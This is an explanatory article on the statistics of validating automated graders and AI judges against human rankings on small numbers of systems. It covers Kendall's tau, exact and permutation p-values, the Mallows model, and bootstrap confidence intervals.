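# Validating automated graders of AI on a small number of systems

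## How an automated grader is validated by ranking systems

An automated grader scores an AI system's output without a person reading it. The oldest kind is the text metric, such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences a machine translation shares with a human translation. An AI judge is a language model that marks an answer or picks the better of two. A safety classifier labels a reply as harmful or harmless. Each grader's result is used in place of a human judgment, so anyone who relies on it needs some evidence that people would have judged the same way.

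Researchers usually validate an automated grader by comparing rankings. They rank several systems (each an AI model or one configuration of it) by human ratings, rank them again by the grader's scores, and report how closely the two rankings match. If the match is close, they call the grader valid and then use it without human ratings. Published checks with nine, sixteen or eighteen systems are easy to find.

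### Why graders replace people

People use automated graders mostly because they cost less than human evaluation. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers of translation software often choose between two systems without human evaluation because it is expensive and slow. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) based the original case for AI judges largely on scale and fast iteration. AI judges now cost very little to use. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) collected some 60,000 responses from five AI judges for about 157 US dollars, or roughly a quarter of a cent per response.

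A less discussed reason is statistical. Human ratings are noisy, so distinguishing two systems of similar quality takes many of them. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, calculated that reliably detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from an idealised annotator who adds no noise of their own. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 translation contest were within three points of each other. A text metric gives nearly the same average every time, so its random error is small. Its weakness is bias, because that average may be consistently wrong.

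Checking an automated grader requires the human ratings it was meant to replace. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, calls this a recursive validation problem. In practice, researchers collect human ratings once, on a limited set of systems, and hope the result holds for other systems.

### The procedure

Suppose that n systems each answer the same m items, an item being one prompt, document or test case. People rate the n × m outputs, and their ratings form the human reference. The grader scores the same outputs. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, arrange each set of scores as a table with a row for every system and a column for every item. Averaging along the rows leaves each system with two numbers, a grader average x̄ᵢ and a human average z̄ᵢ. The system-level correlation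 is the correlation between these averages across the systems:

r = Corr{(x̄₁, z̄₁), (x̄₂, z̄₂), …, (x̄ₙ, z̄ₙ)}

In a study with 20 systems and 1,000 items, averaging each system's scores reduces 20,000 scored outputs to 20 points on a plot.

Real validations depart from this template. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 versions of AI judges and reward models (models trained to predict human preference) each score the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts. They took the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Those votes concerned other prompts, so the people and the judges never saw the same outputs, and the comparison assumes that the two sets of prompts are alike. Han and Kim avoided that assumption by having their judges judge 4,000 Arena contests that people had already voted on. When the raw data are votes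 rather than marks, researchers commonly replace the plain average with a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a strength so that the differences in strength best account for who beat whom.

### Single verdicts and whole systems

One could also check the grader without averaging, by measuring verdict-level agreement, which is how often the grader and a person give the same answer on the same item. The simplest measure is the percentage of matches, but two raters who both say "harmless" most of the time will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often the two raters would match if each gave the same mix of answers but independently of the other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, reports 86.7% agreement between its judge and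 human annotators over 180 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of humans reached 88.9% and 0.76. Across 21 judges on one well-known benchmark, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found kappa between 34 and 41 points below raw agreement.

A grader can do badly on single verdicts and still rank systems well, and the reverse can happen too. Suppose system A answers 70 of every 100 items correctly and system B answers 60. A noisy grader gets a quarter of its verdicts wrong, regardless of which system wrote the answer and whether the answer is correct. On average it passes 60 of A's answers (52.5 of the 70 correct ones plus 7.5 of the 30 wrong ones) and 55 of B's (45 plus 10), so A's lead is halved but A still ranks first. A biased grader makes no mistakes on A and passes 70 of its answers. Its only errors are accepting 12 of B's 40 wrong answers, perhaps because B writes more fluently.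 It therefore passes 72 of B's answers and ranks B first, even though 94% of its verdicts are right, compared with 75% of the noisy grader's.

The noisy grader needs enough items to rank the systems reliably, but adding items does not fix the lopsided grader. With 100 items per system, the noisy grader's standard error for the gap is about 7 points, which is larger than the gap of 5. With 2,000, it falls to about 1.6.

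Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the algebra behind this. Let θ be the share of a system's answers that are correct, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge then passes a share p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). If q₁ and q₀ are the same for both systems, subtraction gives

p_A − p_B = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)(θ_A − θ_B)

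The factor in front shrinks the gap, but it is positive as long as the judge does better than chance, so the order stays the same. When the error rates differ between systems, the formula no longer holds and the measured gap can change sign. Fiedler found such a case on biology questions, where one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another but an AI judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind.

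A grader's average score for a system over m items can be split into the system's true quality, an error specific to that system, and leftover noise from the items. If the noise has variance σ² on each item and is independent across items, its variance in the average is σ²/m, which shrinks as m grows. The error specific to the system does not depend on m.

In practice, averaging can make up for weak agreement on single items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters on five traits of model behaviour. On single samples the correlations ran from 0.14 to 0.60. Agreement was much better when scores were averaged for each of the 25 models, though it stayed poor for deference, the trait where it was weakest. In Han and Kim's data, the two judges that ranked the systems best had kappas of only 0.27 and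 0.30. The kappas were low partly because the reference for each contest was a single visitor's vote, and no judge could match such noisy votes very often.

Accuracy on single verdicts is therefore a doubtful basis for choosing a grader that will rank systems. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked AI judges by their accuracy on single verdicts and by how well they ranked systems. The two rankings differed substantially, even when the systems and items were the same.

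### Measuring the match between two rankings

Imagine five systems, with human averages on a 100-point scale and grader averages on a 10-point scale.

| System | Human average | Grader average | Human rank | Grader rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 8.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 75 | 7.9 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 71 | 8.1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 64 | 7.0 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 50 | 6.1 | 5 | 5 |

Five systems, A to E, make ten pairs. The grader orders nine of them as people do and swaps one, BC. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely, here 9/10 − 1/10 = 0.8. It ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the grader orders as people do, here 0.9. Without ties, each measure can be calculated from the other, since accuracy equals (1 + tau)/2.

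*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) uses a version of tau that adjusts for ties. It is (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)), where P is the number of pairs that agree, Q the number that disagree, T the number tied only by the grader, and U the number tied only by the humans.

Spearman's coefficient works on the ranks. With dᵢ as the difference between a system's two ranks, and no ties, it is 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)). In the example B and C are each off by one place, so the sum is 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Pearson's coefficient uses the averages themselves and measures how near the points lie to a straight line:

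r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²)

Here xᵢ and zᵢ are the two averages of system i, and x̄ and z̄ are their means over all the systems. The formula gives 0.98 for the table.

One swapped pair can give a correlation of 0.98, 0.90 or 0.80, depending on the coefficient. Pearson's is so high here partly because E lies far below the rest and pulls the fitted line towards itself. A reported "correlation of 0.9" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient was used.

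Kocmi and colleagues argue for pairwise accuracy because the real decision is nearly always whether to ship a new system or keep the old one. Tau is almost as easy to read when converted to pairs. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and each reversed pair lowers tau by 2/36, or about 0.06. The judges in Han and Kim's study had taus from 0.17 to 0.89. A tau of 0.89 means two reversed pairs, and 0.17 means 15, where random guessing would average 18. But tau does not show why a pair was reversed, and with nine systems, Han and Kim could not tell from tau alone whether a judge's errors were random or tied to particular systems.

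### Three claims that rest on the same number

A tau of 0.8 on systems A to E can support the claim that the grader ordered these five systems nearly as people did. The claim doesn't extend to other systems. Noise in the average scores can make it wrong, but more items or more human ratings will reduce that noise. The grader can easily score more items, including ones that people haven't rated. Deutsch and colleagues found in 2022 that scoring summarizers on the full test set of 11,490 articles, instead of only the 100 that people had rated, cut the variance of the metrics' averages by about 99%. Hardly anyone needs the claim, though, because whoever ran the validation already has the human ranking of those five systems.

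Users usually want to know whether the grader will correctly order other systems, such as next month's model or two candidate versions of a product. Graders almost always score systems that played no part in the validation, as Deutsch and colleagues observed in 2021. For this purpose, A to E are a sample, and the sample size that matters most is the number of systems, n. Each system supplies only one instance of the error tied to a system, however many items it answers. A million items would fix the five averages almost exactly but would still show how the grader treats only five systems. The ten pairs are not ten separate tests either, because each system appears in four of them. If the grader overrates C, the error shifts all four of C's comparisons in C's favor.

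Wei and Jia examined how often several machine translation metrics ranked pairs of systems incorrectly, and split these errors into noise in the human labels, random variation from the finite test set, and bias. BLEU disagreed with the human ranking on 14.1% of pairs, and bias accounted for 12.7 points of that. Perfect labels and an unlimited number of test items would therefore have reduced BLEU's error by only 1.4 points.

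Researchers also use the same coefficient to claim that one grader is better than another. They compare two correlations computed on the same systems against the same human reference, and the difference can be tiny. The best judge in the study by Gera and colleagues had a tau of 0.83 and the next two had 0.82, a difference of about ten pairs out of more than 1,700. Kocmi and colleagues found a wider gap. Over 3,344 pairs of translation systems, the metric COMET (a neural network trained on human ratings) matched the human order 83.4% of the time and BLEU 74.6%. Some of the misses were near-ties that the human raters could not reliably separate either. On the 1,717 pairs where the difference in human scores was statistically significant, the figures rose to 96.5% and 88.2%.

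## How often chance produces a good-looking ranking

In the example with systems A to E, the grader reversed one of the ten pairs and had a tau of 0.8. A grader whose scores have nothing to do with quality could do equally well by luck. With so few systems, the exact probability of this is easy to calculate, and it does not depend on how the scores are distributed.

### Counting the orderings

If a grader is worthless, every ordering of the n systems is equally likely. There are n! of them (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so five systems have 120. Without ties, tau depends only on k, the number of pairs that the grader puts in the opposite order to people:

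tau = 1 − 4k / (n(n − 1))

One can count the orderings that have each value of k by building every ordering one system at a time, from the best to the worst in the human ranking. A new system reverses no pairs if it goes to the bottom of the grader's list, one pair if it goes one place higher, and so on up to the top. The fifth system therefore adds between zero and four reversed pairs.

Four systems have 1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3 and 1 orderings with zero to six reversed pairs. Five systems have two reversed pairs when the first four have zero, one or two and the fifth adds the rest, which gives 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 orderings. Five systems have 1, 4, 9, 15, 20, 22, 20, 15, 9, 4 and 1 orderings with zero to ten reversed pairs. These counts are called Mahonian numbers, and *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, in the online encyclopedia of integer sequences (OEIS), gives the rule for any number of systems.

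With five systems, 5 of the 120 possible orderings have at most one pair reversed relative to the human ranking, so a grader that ranks at random has a 4.2% chance (5/120) of reaching a tau of 0.8 or more. Its chance of reaching 0.6 or more is 11.7% (14/120). With four systems, it matches the human ranking perfectly one time in 24. *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient* (Abdi, 2007) works through all 24 orderings for two experts who rank four wines and disagree about a single pair. Their tau is 0.67, and two unrelated rankings would do at least that well 17% of the time, even though 0.67 looks like strong agreement.

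With nine systems, a tau of 0.5 means that 9 of the 36 pairs are reversed. Of the 362,880 possible orderings, 13,640 (3.8%) are at least that good. Han and Kim tested five AI judges on nine systems. A judge that ranked the systems at random would get a tau at least as high as their best judge's, 0.89, about once in 8,000 attempts. It would reach 0.67, the tau of two other judges, 0.6% of the time. It would reach the lowest tau in the study, 0.17, in 31% of attempts, so the rankings give no real reason to think that the lowest-scoring judge was better than chance.

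### The spread of tau, and a table

The same construction gives the spread of tau. For a worthless grader, the i-th system added is equally likely to contribute any number of reversed pairs from 0 to i − 1, independently of the others. That contribution has variance (i² − 1)/12. Adding up the contributions and converting from k to tau gives

Var(tau) = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

The average tau is zero. The standard deviation is 0.41 with five systems, 0.25 with ten and 0.16 with twenty, so it falls slowly.

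Spearman's coefficient varies more widely, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) when two rankings are unrelated. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen AI models and gave this standard deviation as about 0.27. They considered fifteen models enough to tell strong agreement from little or none, and they cite advice to use at least ten. A Spearman coefficient of 0.25 between two of their tests would be within one standard deviation of zero.

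The last two columns of the table show the lowest tau that a worthless grader has at most a 5% chance and at most a 1% chance of reaching. These values come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*.

| Systems (n) | Pairs | Standard deviation of tau | Chance of tau ≥ 0.5 | Tau for 5% | Tau for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.49 | 16.7% | 1.000 | none |
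| 5 | 10 | 0.41 | 11.7% | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.35 | 6.8% | 0.733 | 0.867 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.32 | 6.8% | 0.619 | 0.810 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.29 | 5.4% | 0.571 | 0.714 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.27 | 3.8% | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.467 | 0.600 |
| 11 | 55 | 0.23 | 1.3% | 0.418 | 0.564 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.22 | 1.0% | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| 13 | 78 | 0.21 | 0.7% | 0.359 | 0.513 |
| 14 | 91 | 0.20 | 0.5% | 0.363 | 0.473 |
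| 15 | 105 | 0.19 | 0.4% | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.19 | 0.3% | 0.317 | 0.433 |
| 17 | 136 | 0.18 | 0.2% | 0.309 | 0.426 |
| 18 | 153 | 0.17 | 0.1% | 0.294 | 0.412 |
| 19 | 171 | 0.17 | 0.1% | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.16 | 0.1% | 0.274 | 0.379 |

The 5% threshold for tau rises slightly between 13 and 14 systems because tau can take only certain values. With 13 systems, a ranking with 25 reversed pairs just qualifies, since chance produces one at least that good 4.999% of the time.

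### Why the usual p-values go wrong

These probabilities are p-values: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the grader is worthless. They are one-sided because they count only agreement with people. A two-sided p-value also counts equally strong disagreement, which doubles the figure because the distribution is symmetric.

The smallest possible exact two-sided p-value for tau with n systems is 2/n!, because a perfect match is one of n! orderings and the fully reversed ordering is just as extreme. This minimum is 8.3% for four systems, 1.7% for five and 0.3% for six. With only four systems, even a grader that ranks them perfectly cannot reach a two-sided p-value below 5%.

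Software often reports smaller p-values because it uses an asymptotic formula, which becomes accurate only as n grows. For tau, the usual formula divides the coefficient by its standard deviation and compares the result with the normal distribution. Abdi considers this satisfactory above ten items, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*, likewise prescribes special tables for four to ten. With four systems in perfect agreement, the normal formula gives a two-sided p-value of 4.2%, below the conventional 5% threshold, while the exact value is 8.3%.

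Spearman's coefficient can mislead even more. The standard test converts it to t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)) and computes the p-value from a t-distribution, which assumes normally distributed data. For systems A to E, ρ was 0.9, which gives a two-sided p-value of 3.7%. The exact value is 8.3%, because 5 of the 120 possible orderings have a ρ of 0.9 or higher and another 5 have a ρ of −0.9 or lower. If the grader had matched the human ranking perfectly, the formula would have divided by zero and given a p-value of zero, however few systems there were.

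A permutation test avoids these problems. It keeps the human scores in place, shuffles the grader's averages among the systems, recalculates the correlation each time, and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as high as the observed one. With up to about eight systems, a computer can go through every ordering in moments. *LeMat-Synth* (2025), a project that extracts materials-synthesis recipes from scientific papers, used 10,000 shuffles when it compared an AI judge with human scores. It quotes the documentation of SciPy, a Python library, which recommends this test for small samples.

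When there are too many orderings to enumerate, the observed one should count as one of the shuffles. If b of B random shuffles do at least as well, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that weights a model's errors by their consequences, used 9,999 shuffles to compare human and AI scores. None matched the observed correlation, so the p-value was 1/10,000. That test shuffled the scores of many individual records. With only five systems to shuffle, the p-value could not be that small, because about one shuffle in 120 would recreate even a perfect match. A tiny p-value from a handful of systems usually means that the test shuffled individual items even though the claim was about systems.

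SciPy can calculate an exact p-value for tau only when there are no ties. According to R Documentation's *Kendall rank correlation*, one R function is exact without ties and uses a normal approximation when there are any. StatsDirect's *Kendall's Tau Distribution* describes R's built-in test as exact for fewer than 50 items if none are tied. Rounding two systems' averages to the same number can therefore change the p-value simply because the software switches methods. A permutation test on the tie-adjusted tau works with or without ties.

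### Mediocre graders that look good

Doing better than chance is weak evidence that a grader is accurate. With 18 systems, a tau of 0.294 is significant at the one-sided 5% level, yet a grader with that tau reverses 54 of the 153 pairs, more than a third. A program that only counted words could pass this test in any collection where the better systems happen to write longer answers.

A mediocre grader is a more realistic danger than a worthless one, because few people would deploy a grader they suspected of being worthless. A mediocre grader, which gets about three quarters of pairs right for an average tau of 0.5, can easily look excellent on a small set of systems.

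The Mallows model, a standard probability model for rankings, gives an idea of how often this happens. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, note that people even describe it as the normal distribution for orderings. It gives an ordering with k reversed pairs the probability φᵏ/Z, where φ lies between 0 and 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to one:

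Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹)

At φ = 0, the grader always reproduces the human ranking. At φ = 0.5, each additional pair reversed from the human ranking halves an ordering's probability. At φ = 1, every ordering is equally likely, so the grader is worthless.

For five systems and φ = 0.5, one multiplies each count by the matching power of one half. The counts 1, 4, 9, 15, 20, … become 1, 2, 2.25, 1.875, 1.25, …, and the whole list adds up to 9.54. The orderings with at most one reversed pair account for 3 of that 9.54. The grader therefore reaches a tau of 0.8 or more in 31% of validations, even though its average is only 0.5. To check the average, one can use a formula that Boehmer and colleagues quote for the expected number of reversed pairs:

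E[k] = nφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφⁱ/(1 − φⁱ), summed over i from 1 to n

This gives 2.48 reversed pairs out of ten, hence an expected tau of 0.50.

Modeling an equally mediocre grader on more systems requires a higher φ. Boehmer and colleagues warn that if φ stays fixed, rankings drawn from the model get closer to the central ranking as the number of items grows. With ten systems, keeping φ at 0.5 would raise the expected tau to 0.68, which describes a better grader. Raising φ to 0.65 returns the expected tau to 0.50.

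| Systems | φ | Expected tau of the mediocre grader | Chance that it reaches 0.8 | Chance that a worthless grader reaches 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 31% | 4.2% |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 4.6% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.0% | below 0.001% |

Adding systems makes both mediocre and worthless graders less likely to reach 0.8, but the probability falls much faster for worthless ones. With ten systems, a mediocre grader is about 250 times as likely as a worthless one to reach 0.8. A p-value is calculated only for a worthless grader, so even a very small p-value can be falsely reassuring if the grader might be mediocre.

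Statistical significance also becomes weaker evidence of quality as the number of systems grows. With five systems, significance at the one-sided 5% level requires a tau of at least 0.8, which the mediocre grader reaches 31% of the time. With ten systems, it requires only 0.467, which a similar grader reaches 65% of the time. The larger study is still better, but readers need to look at the size of tau rather than whether it was significant.

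Han and Kim used a stricter criterion. Before collecting the judges' verdicts on their main sample, they registered the prediction that the median tau across judges would exceed 0.8. The observed median was 0.67. With nine systems, a judge can reverse at most three pairs and still exceed 0.8. Under the Mallows model, a judge with an expected tau of 0.5 would do this about 6% of the time (φ = 0.63). A threshold of 0.8 on nine systems is therefore reasonably good at excluding a single mediocre judge, but less so if someone tries many judges and reports the best.

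A mediocre score can rank a few systems perfectly by chance. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) proposes a score for predicting how well image classifiers will work on unfamiliar data. In one comparison on chest X-rays, the score put a small group of models in exactly the order of their measured performance. The text gives the number of models as five but names six. With six, a worthless score would produce a perfect ranking once in 720 attempts, and a mediocre one (φ = 0.54) about once in 25. The result is good evidence against both possibilities, though the evidence against a mediocre score is weaker than the p-value might suggest. The case for the score rests more on the 44 models in the main study.

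### Good graders that look poor

A good grader can also score poorly in a small validation. A grader with an expected tau of 0.8 orders about nine pairs in ten correctly. On five systems (φ = 0.22), it scores 0.6 or lower in 26% of validations. These scores are too low to distinguish it from a worthless grader, because significance with five systems requires 0.8. On ten systems (φ = 0.36), it scores 0.6 or lower in 7% of validations and misses significance in fewer than 1%. Mahbub and Biswas calculated that 27 models give a more than 96.6% chance of detecting a true Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more.

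Reaching 0.8 on five systems is only weak evidence that a grader is good. The good grader does so in 74% of validations and the mediocre one in 31%, so the good one is only about 2.4 times as likely to get such a result. If good and mediocre graders were equally common, 30% of those reaching 0.8 would be mediocre. If mediocre graders were three times as common, which seems at least as plausible for untested prompts, more than half would be.

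On ten systems, the good grader reaches a tau of 0.8 in 55% of validations and the mediocre one in 4.6%, a ratio of about twelve to one. If equal numbers of each kind were tested, only 8% of the graders reaching 0.8 would be mediocre. But the cutoff now rejects the good grader in 45% of validations, because that grader's average tau is 0.8. Lowering the cutoff would let through more good graders but also more mediocre ones, and only adding systems reduces both errors.

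The same random variation affects comparisons between graders. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) says that rankings of text metrics are unstable in system-level studies because those studies include few systems.

### What the Mallows model leaves out

These calculations are rough because the Mallows model assumes systems are evenly spaced. It gives every pair of neighbours in the human ranking the same chance of being reversed (one third at φ = 0.5). Real systems come in clusters. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025), five raters ranked the outputs of eight image models on 200 samples, and only 8 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. The human order of the other 20 pairs may be partly noise, and even an excellent grader would get a lower tau because of them.

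Uneven gaps in quality between systems can also make a grader look better than it is. Suppose two of five systems are far better than the other three, and the grader can tell the two groups apart but orders the systems within each group at random. It always ranks six of the ten pairs correctly and gets each of the other four right half the time. Its tau averages 0.6 and is at least 0.8 in a third of validations, yet it cannot help anyone choose between two similar systems.

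The Mallows model does not allow ties, so it cannot represent a grader that often rates two systems as equal. It also cannot represent a consistent bias towards one developer's style, because it draws a new ordering for each validation. A grader with that bias will make the same mistake whenever that developer's systems appear.

Han and Kim simulated errors more realistically by keeping each judge's rate of ties, and its rate of agreement with the voters on the remaining contests, but placing the disagreements at random. All five observed taus, even the 0.17, fell within the range that covered 95% of the simulated values, so random error could explain them. But when Han and Kim compared the judges' preferences with those of the voters for each developer, they found that the weakest judge strongly favoured one company's systems.

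## Confidence intervals and the uncertainty from the choice of systems

A p-value compares a grader only with a worthless one, whereas a confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. In a validation, the true value is the tau that the grader would have over all systems of the kind the researchers sampled. A good method for making 95% intervals produces intervals that contain this value in about 95% of validations. With few systems, the intervals are wide, and some common methods of calculating them leave out the main source of error.

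### A formula that depends on the number of systems

The quickest interval uses a transformation that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for Pearson's coefficient. A coefficient near 1 has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall, so its errors are lopsided. The function atanh(tau) = ½ ln((1 + tau)/(1 − tau)) stretches the ends of the scale until the errors are roughly normal and have about the same spread whatever the true value. One adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors on the stretched scale, then converts back with the inverse function, tanh:

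tanh(atanh(tau) ± 1.96 · √(0.437/(n − 4)))

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, give the interval in this form and trace the constant 0.437 to work from 1957.

For an observed tau of 0.8, atanh(tau) is 1.099. With five systems the margin is 1.296, so the limits on the stretched scale are −0.197 and 2.394, which convert back to −0.19 and 0.98.

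| Systems | 95% interval around a tau of 0.8 | Share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.19 to 0.98 | 40% to 99% |
| 9 | 0.48 to 0.93 | 74% to 97% |
| 20 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 82% to 95% |

With five systems, a tau of 0.8 is compatible with both a nearly perfect grader and one that ranks systems worse than chance. (Nine systems cannot produce a tau of exactly 0.8, since the nearest possible values are 0.78 and 0.83, but the row shows the scale of the uncertainty.) Han and Kim tested AI judges on nine systems. For their lowest tau, 0.17, the formula gives an interval of −0.39 to 0.63, and for their median, 0.67, it gives 0.22 to 0.88. Even with the 63 systems that Gera and colleagues used, the interval around their best judge's tau of 0.83 is about 0.77 to 0.88.

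These figures are rough, especially the first two rows of the table. The formula is undefined at four systems, where it divides by zero, and at a tau of 1, where atanh is infinite. Bonett and Wright consider its variance accurate only for coefficients below 0.8 in absolute value, and they report that the interval works reasonably well for more than ten observations. The second limit comes from simulations in Long and Cliff's *Confidence intervals for Kendall's tau* (1997), where the smallest samples had ten observations and the highest true tau was 0.71. Applying the formula to a tau of 0.8 on five or nine systems is therefore an extrapolation.

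It also assumes that the grader's averages and the human averages follow a joint normal distribution, possibly after either scale is rescaled in a way that preserves order. Systems that form clusters, or that include one scoring far below the rest, do not fit this assumption. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, object to the widespread use of such approximations and note that Borkowf showed in 2002 that they are inaccurate. They derive intervals that do not assume normality and that allow for ties, but these also rely on large-sample theory.

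One can also estimate the variance from the data instead of using a constant, and in Long and Cliff's simulations an interval of this kind had the best coverage. For each system i, let Cᵢ be the number of its pairs that the grader orders as people do minus the number that it reverses, and let C̄ be the average of these. Kiriliouk, Segers and Tsukahara (2019), in *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas*, give the estimate

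σ² = 2/(n(n − 1)) · [2(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)²) · Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)² + 1 − tau²]

In the example with systems A to E, where the grader swapped only B and C, the values of Cᵢ are 4, 2, 2, 4 and 4. The variance is 0.072 and the standard error is 0.27, so the 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 1.33. The upper limit is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The lower limit is too optimistic, because the exact two-sided p-value for the same data was 8.3%, which does not rule out a worthless grader. A variance estimated from five systems is very uncertain.

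### Resampling items, systems or both

A bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling from the data. In 2021, Deutsch and colleagues pointed out that researchers can resample the table of scores by system (its rows), by item (its columns) or by both. Their most general version works like this:

1. Draw n systems at random from the n systems, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
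2. Draw m items from the m items in the same way.
3. Build a new table from the chosen rows and columns, using the same draws for the grader's scores and for the human ratings.
4. Average each row and calculate the correlation between the two sets of averages.
5. Repeat many times, sort the correlations, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the interval.

Leaving out the first step gives a bootstrap of items only, and leaving out the second gives a bootstrap of systems only. The code differs by one line, but the first interval measures uncertainty from the choice of items and the second from the choice of systems.

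| Resampled | Held fixed | Claim that the interval supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Systems | The grader would order these same systems about this well on other items of the same kind |
| Systems | Items | The grader would order other systems of the same kind about this well on these same items |
| Systems and items | Nothing | The grader would order other systems of the same kind about this well on other items of the same kind |

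A confidence interval computed by resampling items leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of systems, because every resample contains the same systems. If the grader overrates system C because of its style, it does so in nearly all of the resamples. With hundreds of items, as is usual, the result is a narrow interval around a tau that includes this error. The interval doesn't account for the chance that the next set of systems will contain three like C, or none.

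### How the intervals fared on other systems

Deutsch and colleagues tested the methods on three collections of human-rated summaries. TAC 2008, a shared task, had 58 systems and 48 items. SummEval had 16 systems and REALSumm had 25, each with 100 news articles. The grader was QAEval, which generates questions from a reference summary and checks how many of them the new summary answers. They used Pearson's correlation coefficient.

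They split the systems at random into two halves and did the same with the items. They calculated a 95% interval from the first half and checked whether it contained the correlation observed in the second half, which shared no systems or items with the first. They repeated this 1,000 times for each method and collection.

| Method | TAC 2008 (58 systems) | SummEval (16 systems) | REALSumm (25 systems) |
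|---|---|---|---|
| Items only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Systems and items | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

The intervals from resampling only the items did not contain the other half's correlation in 30 to 42% of trials. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the systems contribute more variance than the items do, and they recommend resampling both. They attribute the remaining shortfalls to differences among the systems and among the items.

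Their target of 95% is stricter than it looks. A standard confidence interval is supposed to contain the true correlation, but here it had to contain a second estimate with random error of its own. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the first contains the second only about 83% of the time. Measured against that 83%, resampling only the systems came fairly close to an ordinary 95% confidence interval. Resampling both systems and items gave something closer to a prediction of what another validation of the same size would find, which a practitioner may well prefer. Resampling only the items gave intervals that were too narrow for either purpose.

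Splitting SummEval also leaves only eight systems in each half, so the 98% in the table comes from very wide intervals.

Deutsch and colleagues then bootstrapped both systems and items, using all the systems, to get confidence intervals for Kendall's tau. For ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74 on the 58 TAC systems and −0.09 to 0.84 on the 16 SummEval systems. They translate the SummEval interval into 9 to 54% of pairs ordered wrongly (the rounded limits give 8 to 55%). So the data could not rule out that one of the most widely used metrics in summarization did slightly worse than chance on systems of this kind. Deutsch and colleagues doubt that the true figure is at either extreme, since most of the resampled values lay well inside the interval. They also cite Rankel and colleagues, who in 2013 estimated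 an error rate of around 37% for the best systems in the TAC contests.

### What more items can repair

In 2022, Deutsch and colleagues also measured how scoring the full test set, instead of only the 100 articles with human ratings, affected graders' rankings of the systems. A grader's rankings from two different random sets of 100 articles would agree with a tau of only about 0.6 to 0.8, compared with close to 1 when it scored the full test set.

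The effect on the confidence intervals depended on what was resampled.

| Resampled | Narrowing on SummEval | Narrowing on REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 51% | 16% |
| Systems and items | 14% | 12% |
| Systems | 1% | 6% |

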